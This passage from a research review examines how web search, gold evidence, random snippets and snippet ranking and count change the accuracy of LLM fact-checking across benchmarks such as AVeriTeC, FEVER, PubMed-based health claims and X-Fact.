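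The gain from search depends on which claim-only score it is measured against. With search, Grok 4.3 scored 30 points higher than when it answered quickly, but only 12 points higher than when it answered with thinking. GPT-5-nano's gains were 37 and 21 points. If the search mode also makes a model reason for longer, the smaller gains are closer to the effect of the search results themselves. The search prompt also included an instruction to rely on evidence rather than plausibility, which could also have helped.

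The gains varied by topic and language. With thinking enabled, Grok 4.3 gained only 0.3 points from search on French finance claims, although that group has just 106 claims. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 59.5 on the same claims and 83.6 on Japanese finance claims.

Singh and colleagues also gave the models the links that the notes' writers had cited, alongside ordinary search. Grok 4.3 gained another 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano another 1.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.7, a change small enough to be chance. Ordinary search had therefore provided most of the benefit. However, the models searched after the notes and much of the related news coverage had appeared, so a system checking a claim in its first hour would have less to find.

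The gains in *CommunityFact* are large because the claims are recent and the models can look up what has happened since training. The same applies to open questions about fresh news. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), switching off search lowered models' accuracy by 17 to 74.5 points.

On legal claims, by contrast, accuracy was slightly lower with web search. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 500 claims about US Supreme Court law, which the model had to label supported, refuted or overruled. The only difference between the conditions was access to OpenAI's web search tool. Accuracy was 60.0% without search and 57.4% with it, a loss of 13 correct verdicts. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%.

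The way Putta and colleagues made the claims partly explains why search didn't help. A language model wrote them from case summaries in everyday language, with instructions to leave out party names and dates, so each claim states a general principle without the words that would lead a search engine to the right case. The tool sometimes returned cases on loosely related points, and GPT-4o also became slightly worse at naming the cases that decided the claim. The fall in accuracy is small enough that chance could explain it, but the test gives no sign of a benefit.

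### Whether stronger models gain less

Under the fix-and-break formula, a model with higher claim-only accuracy gains less from search unless it has a higher fix rate or a lower break rate. A stronger model could have both if it writes its own queries, because better queries can find better evidence.

In Quelle and Bovet's test, the model with the higher starting accuracy gained less from search. On the true or false split, GPT-3.5 started at 63.5% and gained 9.8 percentage points, while GPT-4 started at 75.2% and gained 3.0. If search corrected the same share of wrong answers and spoiled the same share of right answers for both models, those shares would have to be about 47% and 11%. Search would then stop helping at a starting accuracy of about 80%. Nobody has measured the actual shares, and two gains aren't enough to test whether they are the same for both models. Still, GPT-4 could have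 gained less without using the search results any worse than GPT-3.5.

Vu-Minh, Vo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking Evidence-Augmented Large Language Models for Misinformation Fact-Checking* after testing eight models from the Gemini and GPT-4 families on 1,267 LIAR claims. The best models, such as GPT-4.5, beat older fact-checking systems without search. They concluded that the smaller models might be good enough only when a system retrieves evidence for them.

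Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, compared four Llama 3 models of three sizes on 17,856 PolitiFact claims. They sent each claim to Google word for word and kept the top ten results. To limit leaked verdicts, they excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". The table gives the results as percentages, without and with this evidence.

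| Model | Three labels: accuracy | Three labels: macro-F1 | Five labels: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.4 → 49.8 | 32.2 → 39.0 | 27.3 → 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 → 52.5 | 38.9 → 44.8 | 29.3 → 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.2 → 55.6 | 49.9 → 52.1 | 35.6 → 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.6 → 58.9 | 52.4 → 55.0 | 35.7 → 40.5 |

(Sahitaj and colleagues also tested two labels, but the table leaves those results out because their accuracy and micro-F1 don't match, as they should.)

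In Sahitaj and colleagues' three-label tests, web search improved macro-F1 more for the smaller models. The 3B and 8B models gained 6.8 and 5.9 points, and the two 70B models gained 2.2 and 2.6. The accuracy gains are closer together, and a statistical test found no significant difference between model sizes (p = 0.167). The 3B model also improved most in the quality of its written justifications, as scored by another language model. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the larger models benefited most.

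All four Llama models gained far less from web search than the models in *CommunityFact*. Sahitaj and colleagues removed published fact-checks, used claims from as far back as 2007 and asked for finer distinctions than true or false. Their models also received only the results of searching for the claim's exact wording and couldn't try another query. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain, but the two studies differ too much to tell which mattered most.

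Tian and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since GPT-4-0125 gained more from search than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4-0125 also needed new information less, because its training data ran to December 2023 and covered the whole period of the claims, while GPT-3.5's ended before the first of them. The counts behind the F1 scores show that both models judged 499 of the 588 claims correctly without search, so neither had more errors to fix. With search, GPT-4-0125 gained 15 correct verdicts and GPT-3.5 gained 8. The difference must therefore come from the fix and break rates. Tian and colleagues think that better models break a claim into more useful queries, and they noticed that GPT-4-0613's queries were more concise than GPT-3.5's.

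The two 70B Llama models also gained different amounts from search on five labels. Their claim-only scores were within 0.1 points of each other, but the newer model gained 4.8 points and the older one 3.3. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, models with similar claim-only accuracy on facts that had changed since training gained between 27 and 42 points from search, and the larger gpt-oss-120b gained more than the smaller qwen3-8b.

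These results suggest that when two models are equally accurate without search, the more capable one gains more from it. When the stronger model already knows much more about the claims, it can gain less from search than the weaker one. This difference in knowledge is smaller for new events, which is one reason to expect the best models to keep benefiting from search on current news.

Without search, GPT-4-0613 got none of the 11 true claims right, so all seven that it got right with search must be fixes. Depending on whether search also fixed its two errors on false claims, the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that search corrected) was between 54% and 69%, and the break rate (the share of right answers that search made wrong) was between 7% and 9%. At these rates, search stops helping at a starting accuracy of about 88%, and GPT-4-0613 started at 87%. The rates come from only 13 initial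 errors, so it would be unsafe to apply them to another model.

Poor retrieval can produce a much higher break rate, even in a recent model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims with identical prompts. Instead of live web search, it used TF-IDF, which ranks text by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Adding the retrieved text lowered accuracy from 81.0% (51 correct verdicts) to 38.1% (24), so at least 27 of the 51 correct verdicts were overturned, a break rate of 53% or more. On 55 claims about climate change, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 60.0%.

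## The deciding passage compared with what search returns

When search results make a model less accurate, either the search returned the wrong text or the model misread the right text. Comparing the claim alone with the claim plus search results doesn't show which happened. That takes a third condition, in which the same model judges the same claims with the gold evidence, the passage that human annotators used to choose the correct label. If gold evidence raises the score and search results don't, the problem is the search. If gold evidence doesn't raise the score either, a better search won't raise it.

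In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models when gold evidence replaced the retrieved text. The models could evidently use good evidence, which means much of the problem was in the retrieval. On ClimateCheck, a collection of social media claims about climate change, the best retrieval method put only 26% of the relevant scientific abstracts in its top 20 results. Adding retrieved text made the language models less accurate on these claims than they were with the claim alone.

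A model given gold evidence can also draw on its parametric knowledge, so its score doesn't measure reading alone. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the gold evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and was right on 27. A model with 27 billion gave one on 21 claims and was right on 17.

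Gold evidence can also reveal the label "not enough information". When annotators find nothing that settles a claim, the evidence they record usually looks thin, so a model can pick that label without understanding the claim.

### The first AVeriTeC systems

Schlichtkrull and colleagues used the three conditions when they released AVeriTeC in 2023. Their system searched Google with keywords from the claim and with questions that a language model generated. It kept three sentences, and BERT, a small trained network, classified each one by whether it supported or refuted the claim. The table gives the F1 score for each label.

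| Label | Share of test claims | No search | Full system | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 25.5% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Refuted | 62.0% | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 6.3% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Not enough evidence | 6.2% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

(The paper gives the full system's macro-F1 as 0.23, but its four label scores average 0.34.)

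With gold evidence, the model scored 0.15 higher than the full system. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from the "not enough evidence" label, which applies to 6% of the claims. The annotators wrote their evidence as questions and answers and marked the questions they couldn't answer, so the gold evidence often showed that they had found nothing. On supported and refuted claims, the model scored only 0.05 to 0.07 higher with gold evidence than with the search results.

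Schlichtkrull and colleagues also read the search results for 20 claims and found useful evidence for only 9. Using the annotators' questions as queries would have found correct evidence for 16. Most of the missing evidence was therefore on the web, but the system missed it because it searched with the wrong questions. GPT-3.5 without search had a macro-F1 of 0.39, higher than the full system. Although the two used different models, the comparison shows how little this early search added.

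A year later, the best system in a public competition on AVeriTeC scored 63%, against 11% for an updated version of the original system (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). These are results on AVeriTeC's stricter score, which also requires adequate evidence. For each claim, the organisers supplied a collection of documents, 955 on average, that always included the annotators' sources. For some claims, the collection also included published fact-checks by mistake. Most teams searched this collection, so their scores don't show how well they would have done on the open web. Three teams are known to have used Google instead, and the best of them scored 48% and came fifth.

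### Biomedical claims and PubMed

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, applied the three conditions to 1,752 test claims from five biomedical and health datasets. Of these claims, 49% are labeled supported, 28% contradicted and 23% unaddressed (the evidence doesn't settle the claim). For the search condition, they turned each claim into a query for PubMed, a database of biomedical research abstracts, and reranked the results by relevance to the claim. They saved the top abstracts so that every model received the same ones.

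The table gives the average macro-F1 for two kinds of system that output only a label.

| System | Claim-only | PubMed abstracts | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language models (3 runs) | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |
| Trained classifiers (9 runs) | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |

Picking one of the three labels at random would score about 0.32, so the prompted models did little better than chance when given only the claim. Gold evidence raised their score by 0.317, and the PubMed abstracts raised it by 0.012, about 4% as much. Part of the gain from gold evidence may come from evidence that states the answer, since Deka and Singh note that the right evidence for a public-health claim may be a fact-checker's explanation.

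The trained classifiers started much higher and lost 0.161 with the abstracts. Deka and Singh report how often the abstracts changed a classifier's verdict in each direction, which implies an average fix rate of about 36% and an average break rate of about 47% across the three classifiers. At those rates, retrieval helps only a system that starts below about 43% accuracy, and the classifiers started at 59%.

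The results were poor partly because the search rarely found the original source. The source was among the top ten results for 107 (22.4%) of the 477 claims with a known source in PubMed. Of those 107 claims, 94 came from PubMedQA, a dataset built from the questions that research papers set out to answer. For the other four datasets combined, the search found the source for only 13 of 372 claims.

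Finding the deciding sentence is much easier once the system has the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, gave their system the correct abstract for each of 166 claims from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The five top-ranked sentences included a sentence labelled as evidence for 94% of the claims, compared with 93% when sentences were ranked only by the words they shared with the claim.

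Deka and Singh also tested language models that had to give evidence and an explanation with each label. Across all complete runs, PubMed abstracts raised mean accuracy from 0.408 to 0.423 but lowered mean macro-F1 from 0.394 to 0.385. This would happen if abstracts on the right topic made the models answer "supported", the most common label, more often.

These averages cover 44 runs without PubMed and 43 with it, and the two groups don't contain exactly the same models. Deka and Singh consider matched runs without worked examples the cleanest comparison. Ten models completed such runs with two different prompts, and their average scores are below.

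| Prompt | Accuracy, without → with abstracts | Macro-F1, without → with abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
| PICO | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

The PICO prompt instructs the model to identify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome in the claim before judging it. Retrieval appears to raise accuracy with this prompt but do slight harm with plain instructions. When each condition uses its better prompt, accuracy is 0.43 with or without PubMed abstracts, and macro-F1 is slightly lower with them.

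### How much of the gold benefit a search recovers

Deka and Singh propose a score called utility recovery, which measures how much of the benefit of gold evidence the search results provide. It uses the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. Call this probability p_C with the claim alone, p_R with the retrieved text and p_G with gold evidence. For each claim,

recovery = (p_R − p_C) / (p_G − p_C)

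Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 from the claim alone and 0.80 with gold evidence, so gold evidence adds 0.40. If the retrieved text raises the probability to 0.50, the recovery is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible benefit. If the retrieved text lowers the probability to 0.30, the recovery is −0.25.

The overall score averages the claims for which gold evidence raises the probability, which was 67% of the cases in this study. The formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and limits each claim's value to between −1 and 1. Without this limit, a few claims with a tiny gold benefit could dominate the average, and even with it they can still count for a lot. For example, if gold evidence raises the probability only from 0.40 to 0.42 and the retrieved text lowers it to 0.30, the ratio is −5, and the claim counts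 as −1, the worst possible value.

The three classifiers had average recoveries of −0.11, −0.15 and −0.20, so the abstracts tended to move them away from the correct label. The results differed greatly between the five datasets. In the table, utility recovery comes from the classifiers and macro-F1 from the prompted models that output only a label.

| Dataset | Test claims | Known source in top ten | Utility recovery | Macro-F1, claim-only → PubMed |
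|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 89.5% | 0.68 | 0.118 → 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0% | 0.44 | 0.291 → 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | 6.4% | −0.03 | 0.453 → 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | 0% | −0.22 | 0.335 → 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | 4.8% | −0.38 | 0.257 → 0.224 |

PubMed abstracts helped on PubMedQA and SciFact, whose claims are about research findings. For example, a model wrongly called a claim linking an enzyme level to severe low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes unaddressed until it saw the abstracts. PUBHEALTH contains broader public-health claims and misinformation, for which the evidence may be a news report or official guidance. One of its claims blamed a "Deep State" plot for a train crash involving members of the US Congress. The model correctly called this contradicted from the claim alone, then switched to unaddressed after seeing PubMed abstracts. More than half of the test claims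 come from PUBHEALTH, so it strongly affects the overall averages. Deka and Singh conclude that a system should search PubMed selectively.

Whether a text is useful depends partly on the model that uses it. On HealthFC, retrieval moved the classifiers away from the correct labels but improved the prompted models' macro-F1 by 0.136.

The search helped on SciFact even though it never found the known source. Other abstracts on the same finding may have been good enough. A recall of exactly zero on both SciFact and HealthFC could also mean that the datasets' document numbers didn't match PubMed's, in which case the true overall recall is higher than 22.4%.

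### From one passage to ten pages

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, added intermediate steps between gold evidence and search results. Their 1,738 claims come from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim and recorded the page and passage they relied on. Niwa and colleagues then tested six models with four kinds of input:

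- no evidence
- the passage that the annotators quoted
- up to 6,000 characters of the page around that passage
- up to ten candidate pages, each cut to 600 characters

The table gives macro-F1 when the prompt also stated the date for which the verdict should hold. The last column is the gain from the candidate pages as a share of the gain from the quoted passage.

| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | Full page | Candidate pages | Share of gain kept |
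|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 | 81% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 | 54% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 | 68% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 68% |

Every model scored higher with the candidate pages than with no evidence. GPT-5.1's score fell by 0.060 when it had to find the deciding passage within a page, but only by another 0.011 when it had to choose among pages. The four open models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, lost between 0.032 and 0.080 when they had to choose among pages. This second step mainly tests the choice of source, because the ten 600-character extracts together are about as long as the single page.

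A test that supplies only the deciding passage can make models look more alike than they would be in use. The best and worst models are 0.11 apart with the quoted passage and 0.19 apart with the candidate pages. Without the date in the prompt, the difference grows from 0.08 to 0.25.

Other text in the prompt also easily misled the open models. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer containing the claim, LLM-jp-4's score with the quoted passage fell from 0.741 to 0.370. The model labeled 93% of the claims as supported, although the prompt included a warning that the answer might be wrong. GPT-5.1's score fell much less, from 0.776 to 0.714.

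An open web search would be harder than the candidate-page condition. Whenever the annotators cited a page, the candidates include it, and the extract is centred on the passage they quoted. A real search can miss the page or show the wrong part of it. All the candidates also come from approved sites, such as those of government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers, so the models didn't have to deal with anonymous blogs. Niwa and colleagues also excluded two fact-checking sites to reduce leaked verdicts.

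The label "not enough information", which applies to 32% of the claims, also complicates these results. Annotators used it when they couldn't settle a claim from the candidate pages, and they recorded no deciding passage in those cases. If the models received an empty or obviously unhelpful extract for these claims, they could have inferred the label from that, which would inflate the scores for the quoted passage and the full page. The models were also instructed to use their own knowledge when they had no evidence and not to use it when they had evidence. A system that allowed both might do better than these scores suggest.

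### Errors with the right passage in hand

Even with gold evidence, none of the six Japanese-language results reached 0.80. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced such errors in a system built on an open model with 9 billion parameters, using 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and a harder version of FEVER. In the first test, the system searched small collections containing only annotated evidence. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

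The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle, and in 33 of those cases the complete evidence was in the prompt. The model itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave one, but an automatic check overruled it. For example, one FEVER claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model received a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. It concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The check found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". Someone who looked only at the final answer might have mistaken this for a search failure.

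Systems that judge evidence too strictly make similar errors. *Peerify* (2026) tested systems on claims from peer reviews of research papers and examined 150 errors on one subset. In 83 of them, the system had found the correct passage but did not label the claim as supported because the passage didn't repeat a small detail, such as an exact count, word for word. In 54, the search had missed the passage.

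When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. They also tried systems that planned questions, searched repeatedly or chose their own search tools. None of these systems recovered the lost accuracy, although in the first test they had used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search.

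A model can also fail because it never opens the page it needs. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to pick the relevant page from a list of search results, and it opened no pages in any of those 14 cases. When the prompt already contained the relevant Wikipedia page, it endorsed none. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 claims with the page in the prompt, down from 16 when it had to pick the page itself.

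## Random snippets, top-ranked snippets and too many snippets

Gold evidence shows how much a search could help if it found exactly the right text. Random snippets test the opposite case, since they lengthen the prompt but contain little or nothing relevant to the claim. If a model does as well with random snippets as with the top search results, the content of those results isn't helping it.

Most of the studies described so far gave models the top five or ten results and didn't test other choices. There is therefore much less evidence on which snippets to include, and how many, than on whether to search.

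### What a random-snippet control measures

Researchers can draw random snippets from two places. Snippets from searches for other claims test whether adding any text changes the verdict. A random draw from the claim's own results tests whether the search engine's ranking matters. Top-ranked snippets test the search as people normally use it. If A is the accuracy in each condition, the gain from search splits into three parts:

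A_top − A_claim = (A_other − A_claim) + (A_own − A_other) + (A_top − A_own)

The three brackets are the effects of adding text, of that text being about the claim, and of the ranking. Suppose a model scores 70% from the claim alone, 64% with other claims' snippets, 73% with random snippets from the claim's own results and 75% with the top-ranked ones. The five-point gain is then −6 + 9 + 2. In this example, a better ranking could increase the 2-point gain from ranking, but recovering the 6 points lost by adding text would take a different prompt or a model better at ignoring irrelevant text.

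Irrelevant text can change a verdict by distracting the model or leading it to answer "not enough information". The model can also label the claim false because it finds no support for it, as GPT-4o may have done when Yao and colleagues' prompt contained an empty list of results. Scores for each label help to tell these effects apart.

The random draw also needs a long list of results. If researchers draw five snippets from a list of ten, an average of 2.5 will also be in the top five, so the random and top-ranked conditions will look alike even if the ranking is good. With a list of 50, the average overlap is only half a snippet. Researchers can instead use snippets retrieved for other claims, but in collections of political statements, two claims often concern the same politician, so a "random" snippet may be relevant.

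### The comparison on X-Fact

Gupta and Srikumar (2021) introduced the X-Fact dataset in *X-FACT* and compared judging the claim alone, with random snippets, and with the top five Google snippets. The random snippets were in the same language as the claim but unrelated to it. They didn't test snippets drawn at random from the claim's own search results. They trained mBERT, a small multilingual model, on labelled claims to choose among seven labels. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, averaged over four training runs.

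| Test claims | Claim-only | Random snippets | Top five snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same languages and fact-checking sites as in training | 38.2 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Same languages, new sites | 16.2 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| New languages | 14.7 | 14.9 | 16.5 |

Random snippets made almost no difference. The top five snippets helped a little on familiar sites and in new languages, but not on new sites. The gains were small partly because the snippets often lacked the information needed to classify the claim. Gupta and Srikumar read the results for 100 Hindi claims and judged that only 45% of the snippets gave enough information.

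The effect of the snippets also depended on what else the model received. When both conditions included details such as the speaker, website and dates, snippets raised macro-F1 from 39.4 to 41.9 on familiar sites but lowered it from 16.7 to 16.0 in new languages.

Random snippets didn't hurt mBERT's performance, but they may hurt a prompted language model's. Gupta and Srikumar trained a separate version of mBERT on random snippets, so it could learn to ignore them. A prompted model gets no such training and is often told to rely on the evidence provided.

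A search found no studies that run the same comparison with prompted language models, although some may exist. Available evidence covers only parts of the comparison.

### Language models given text that doesn't settle the claim

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* comes closest to testing random snippets with prompted models, because it supplied only passages written for other claims. Both models left most claims without a definite verdict, because of the irrelevant text or the instructions that came with it.

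Other models keep giving verdicts when the evidence is gone. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim with a set of sentences and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, four times in all. On FEVER, the remaining sentences came from the same document, so they were on a related topic but increasingly unlikely to settle the claim.

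The full text either supported or refuted every test claim. The table shows how often the models gave that original correct verdict on FEVER. The figures after deletion follow from the study's sensitivity scores.

| Model | Full text | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
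| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

The models were instructed to judge strictly from the evidence, so Deng and colleagues count it as a fault when a verdict stays the same after the deletions. They attribute this mainly to knowledge stored in the models' parameters. FEVER's annotators didn't mark every useful sentence, so some verdicts may also have stayed the same after the first deletion because the remaining text still contained good evidence.

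The last two rows show how much training matters. The model with ordinary fine-tuning was trained only on claims that the evidence settled, so it never learned when to answer "not enough information" and kept almost all its verdicts. The other version was also trained on examples with the evidence removed, where the correct answer was "not enough information", and it dropped nearly every verdict. The two versions were almost equally accurate with the full text.

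A low score with irrelevant snippets can therefore mean that a model is following its instructions. If a fact-checking system needs as many correct verdicts as possible, the model should use its parametric knowledge instead. Researchers running a random-snippet test need to state which behaviour they count as correct, and their claim-only and snippet prompts should allow the same use of parametric knowledge.

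### Random documents in question answering

Random text has even appeared to help language models answer questions. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues, 2024) added random documents to those retrieved by a search until the prompt was full. This almost always raised accuracy. With four retrieved documents, the gain was up to 0.07, or 35% in relative terms, which implies that accuracy was about 0.20 without the random documents. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped too, so useful facts in the added text can't explain the gains. Documents related to the question but without the answer did more harm than random ones.

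The benefit from random documents has not held up with newer methods. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the original result, then repeated the test with clearer prompts, newer models and looser output limits. Accuracy rose in every retrieval condition, and the advantage of random documents shrank. The paper attributes the original effect to the combination of prompt, output limits and scoring, and concludes that random text has no general advantage.

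There is little reason to expect such a benefit when checking claims. A verdict is easier to score than a free-text answer because it comes from a short list of labels, so scoring problems are less likely to create a false gain. The harm from related but unhelpful text is more likely to carry over to fact-checking, because a snippet about the wrong event can look like a contradiction, as happened with the Chopin concertos in Yao and colleagues' test.

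In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned DialFact, a fact-checking dataset of claims made in conversations, into multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47% without retrieval and 72% with a simple search. When the researchers added ten random documents to the ten that each retrieval method had found, accuracy fell for most methods. It also fell on a programming task where the model relied heavily on retrieval, scoring 21% without it and 76% with it. On another programming task, where the model scored 88% without retrieval, the random documents had no effect.

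Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text affects models less when they can answer correctly without retrieval. On the task where irrelevant text had no effect, simple retrieval had already lowered accuracy slightly, to 86%, so there was also no benefit to undo. Their test doubled the number of documents by adding irrelevant ones, so the harm could have come from the random content or from the longer prompt. Adding the next ten search results instead would have shown which.

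### How much the ranking adds

If useful search results are spread evenly through the list, taking the top five is no better than taking any five. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) measured this spread for 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from language models' answers. The researchers searched Google for each claim and kept up to ten results. Three annotators marked whether each result supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Results that supported or contradicted the claim counted as informative.

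The first result was informative for 35.6% of the claims, and each of the first five for more than 30%. Results six to nine were each informative for between 27.0% and 29.2% of the claims, and the tenth for 13.3%. The top five therefore contained an average of 1.6 to 1.8 informative results per claim, compared with about 1.5 for a random five of the ten. For these claims, Google's ranking was only slightly better than chance at picking out informative results from the first page.

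The difference may be larger for the claims that fact-checkers choose. The search results contradicted only 2.8% of the claims in this test, whereas most claims in AVeriTeC are false. An informative result can also repeat information from a higher-ranked one.

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested whether a snippet's rank affects verdicts. They trained three types of classifier on PolitiFact and Snopes claims from MultiFC, each with ten Google snippets, then removed the snippets one at a time. Macro-F1 fell more when they started from the top of the list than from the bottom, so the higher-ranked snippets were more useful to the classifiers.

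The same study also tested classifiers given only the snippets. On PolitiFact claims, the BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.282 with the claim alone, 0.292 with the claim and snippets, and 0.359 with the snippets alone. Snippets can therefore predict the label without the claim. Leaked verdicts are one possible reason. Hansen and colleagues removed only results from the site that had published the fact-check, and *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found leaked verdicts among MultiFC's snippets. A snippets-only condition is a useful addition to the random-snippet control, because beating random snippets doesn't prove that a model has compared the claim with the evidence.

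A system can also learn its own ranking. In Augenstein and colleagues' model for MultiFC, the network compares the claim with each snippet j and produces a weight o_j and a set of label scores c_j. It then combines them:

label probabilities = softmax(Σ o_j c_j)

The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Nobody labelled the snippets as useful or useless, so the network had to learn the weights from the claims' verdicts alone. The table shows the average scores across the 26 fact-checking sites.

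| Input | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 0.469 | 0.253 |
| Claim and ten snippets, averaged | 0.438 | 0.248 |
| Claim and ten snippets, learned weights | 0.613 | 0.441 |

With the same ten snippets, one model did slightly worse than using the claim alone and the other did much better. The better model's snippet weights may not explain the whole difference, because it also compared each snippet directly with the claim, while the other model only averaged the snippets. Snippets that leaked the verdict could also have contributed, since a network that learns which snippets predict the label will give those snippets high weights.

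Reranking brought a much smaller gain in a newer system that uses GPT-3.5. In *Fact in Fragments*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) split each claim into simple statements called atomic facts, retrieved five candidate passages for each one and used a trained reranker to keep two. On HOVER, a dataset of claims that combine several facts from Wikipedia, accuracy was 77.4% without retrieved evidence, 78.0% with unfiltered evidence and 78.9% with reranking. Reranking accounted for 0.9 of the 1.5 points gained from retrieval. Because the reranker also reduced the number of passages, the test doesn't show how much of that gain came from better passages and how much from having fewer of them.

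### How many snippets to include

Each extra snippet may contain the deciding fact, but it may also mislead the model or repeat earlier snippets. The results from Song and colleagues suggest that the benefit of adding snippets falls quickly. On average, about three of the ten results for each claim were informative. The annotators found no conclusive evidence for about 40% of the claims, so the informative results must have been concentrated among the rest, at roughly five per claim. For most of those claims, the top five results would already include at least one informative snippet. For the claims without conclusive evidence, the next five would rarely help.

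*Ta'keed* (Althabiti, Alsalka and Atwell, 2024) varied the number of Google snippets for 100 Arabic claims, half true and half false. It used a GPT-3 model that could answer "true", "false" or "other". There was no claim-only condition. The counts in the table are calculated from the recall for each label.

| Snippets | False claims judged correctly (of 50) | True claims judged correctly (of 50) | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
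|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 40 | 29 | 69% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 36 | 35 | 71% | 0.77 |
| 7 | 35 | 37 | 72% | 0.77 |
| 9 | 36 | 32 | 68% | 0.72 |

Althabiti and colleagues conclude that around seven snippets work best, but chance could easily produce this pattern, because the best and worst settings differ by only five correct verdicts and the model's answers were partly random. The number of snippets seems to have affected which labels the model chose more than how often it was right. With three snippets, it recognised the most false claims and the fewest true ones.

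The effect was larger on a different task. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) used Google snippets and a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to sort little-known entities into 27 industry categories. F1 rose from 0.686 with one snippet to 0.768 with five and 0.817 with ten, then fell to 0.777 with fifteen and recovered to 0.810 with twenty. The best number of snippets for this task may be too high for checking claims, because several partial descriptions can together show what a company does, while a claim may depend on a single figure or date.

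Zheng and colleagues got the best results with one or two passages per atomic fact, so a claim with four atomic facts could use up to eight. With too few passages, the model lacked evidence, and with too many, irrelevant ones lowered its accuracy. Splitting a claim into atomic facts gives the model less text to process at once and gives each part of the claim its own search.

The right number of snippets also depends on the model. In Niwa and colleagues' test, having to choose among ten pages reduced the performance of the open models more than that of GPT-5.1.

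### Where the deciding passage appears

A useful passage can also lose its value because of the text around it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli et al., 2025) tested five open models on claims from HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER, each labelled "supports" or "refutes". Claim-only accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.83. Adding only the gold evidence raised accuracy in every case, by 0.01 to 0.20, with the largest gains on FEVEROUS.

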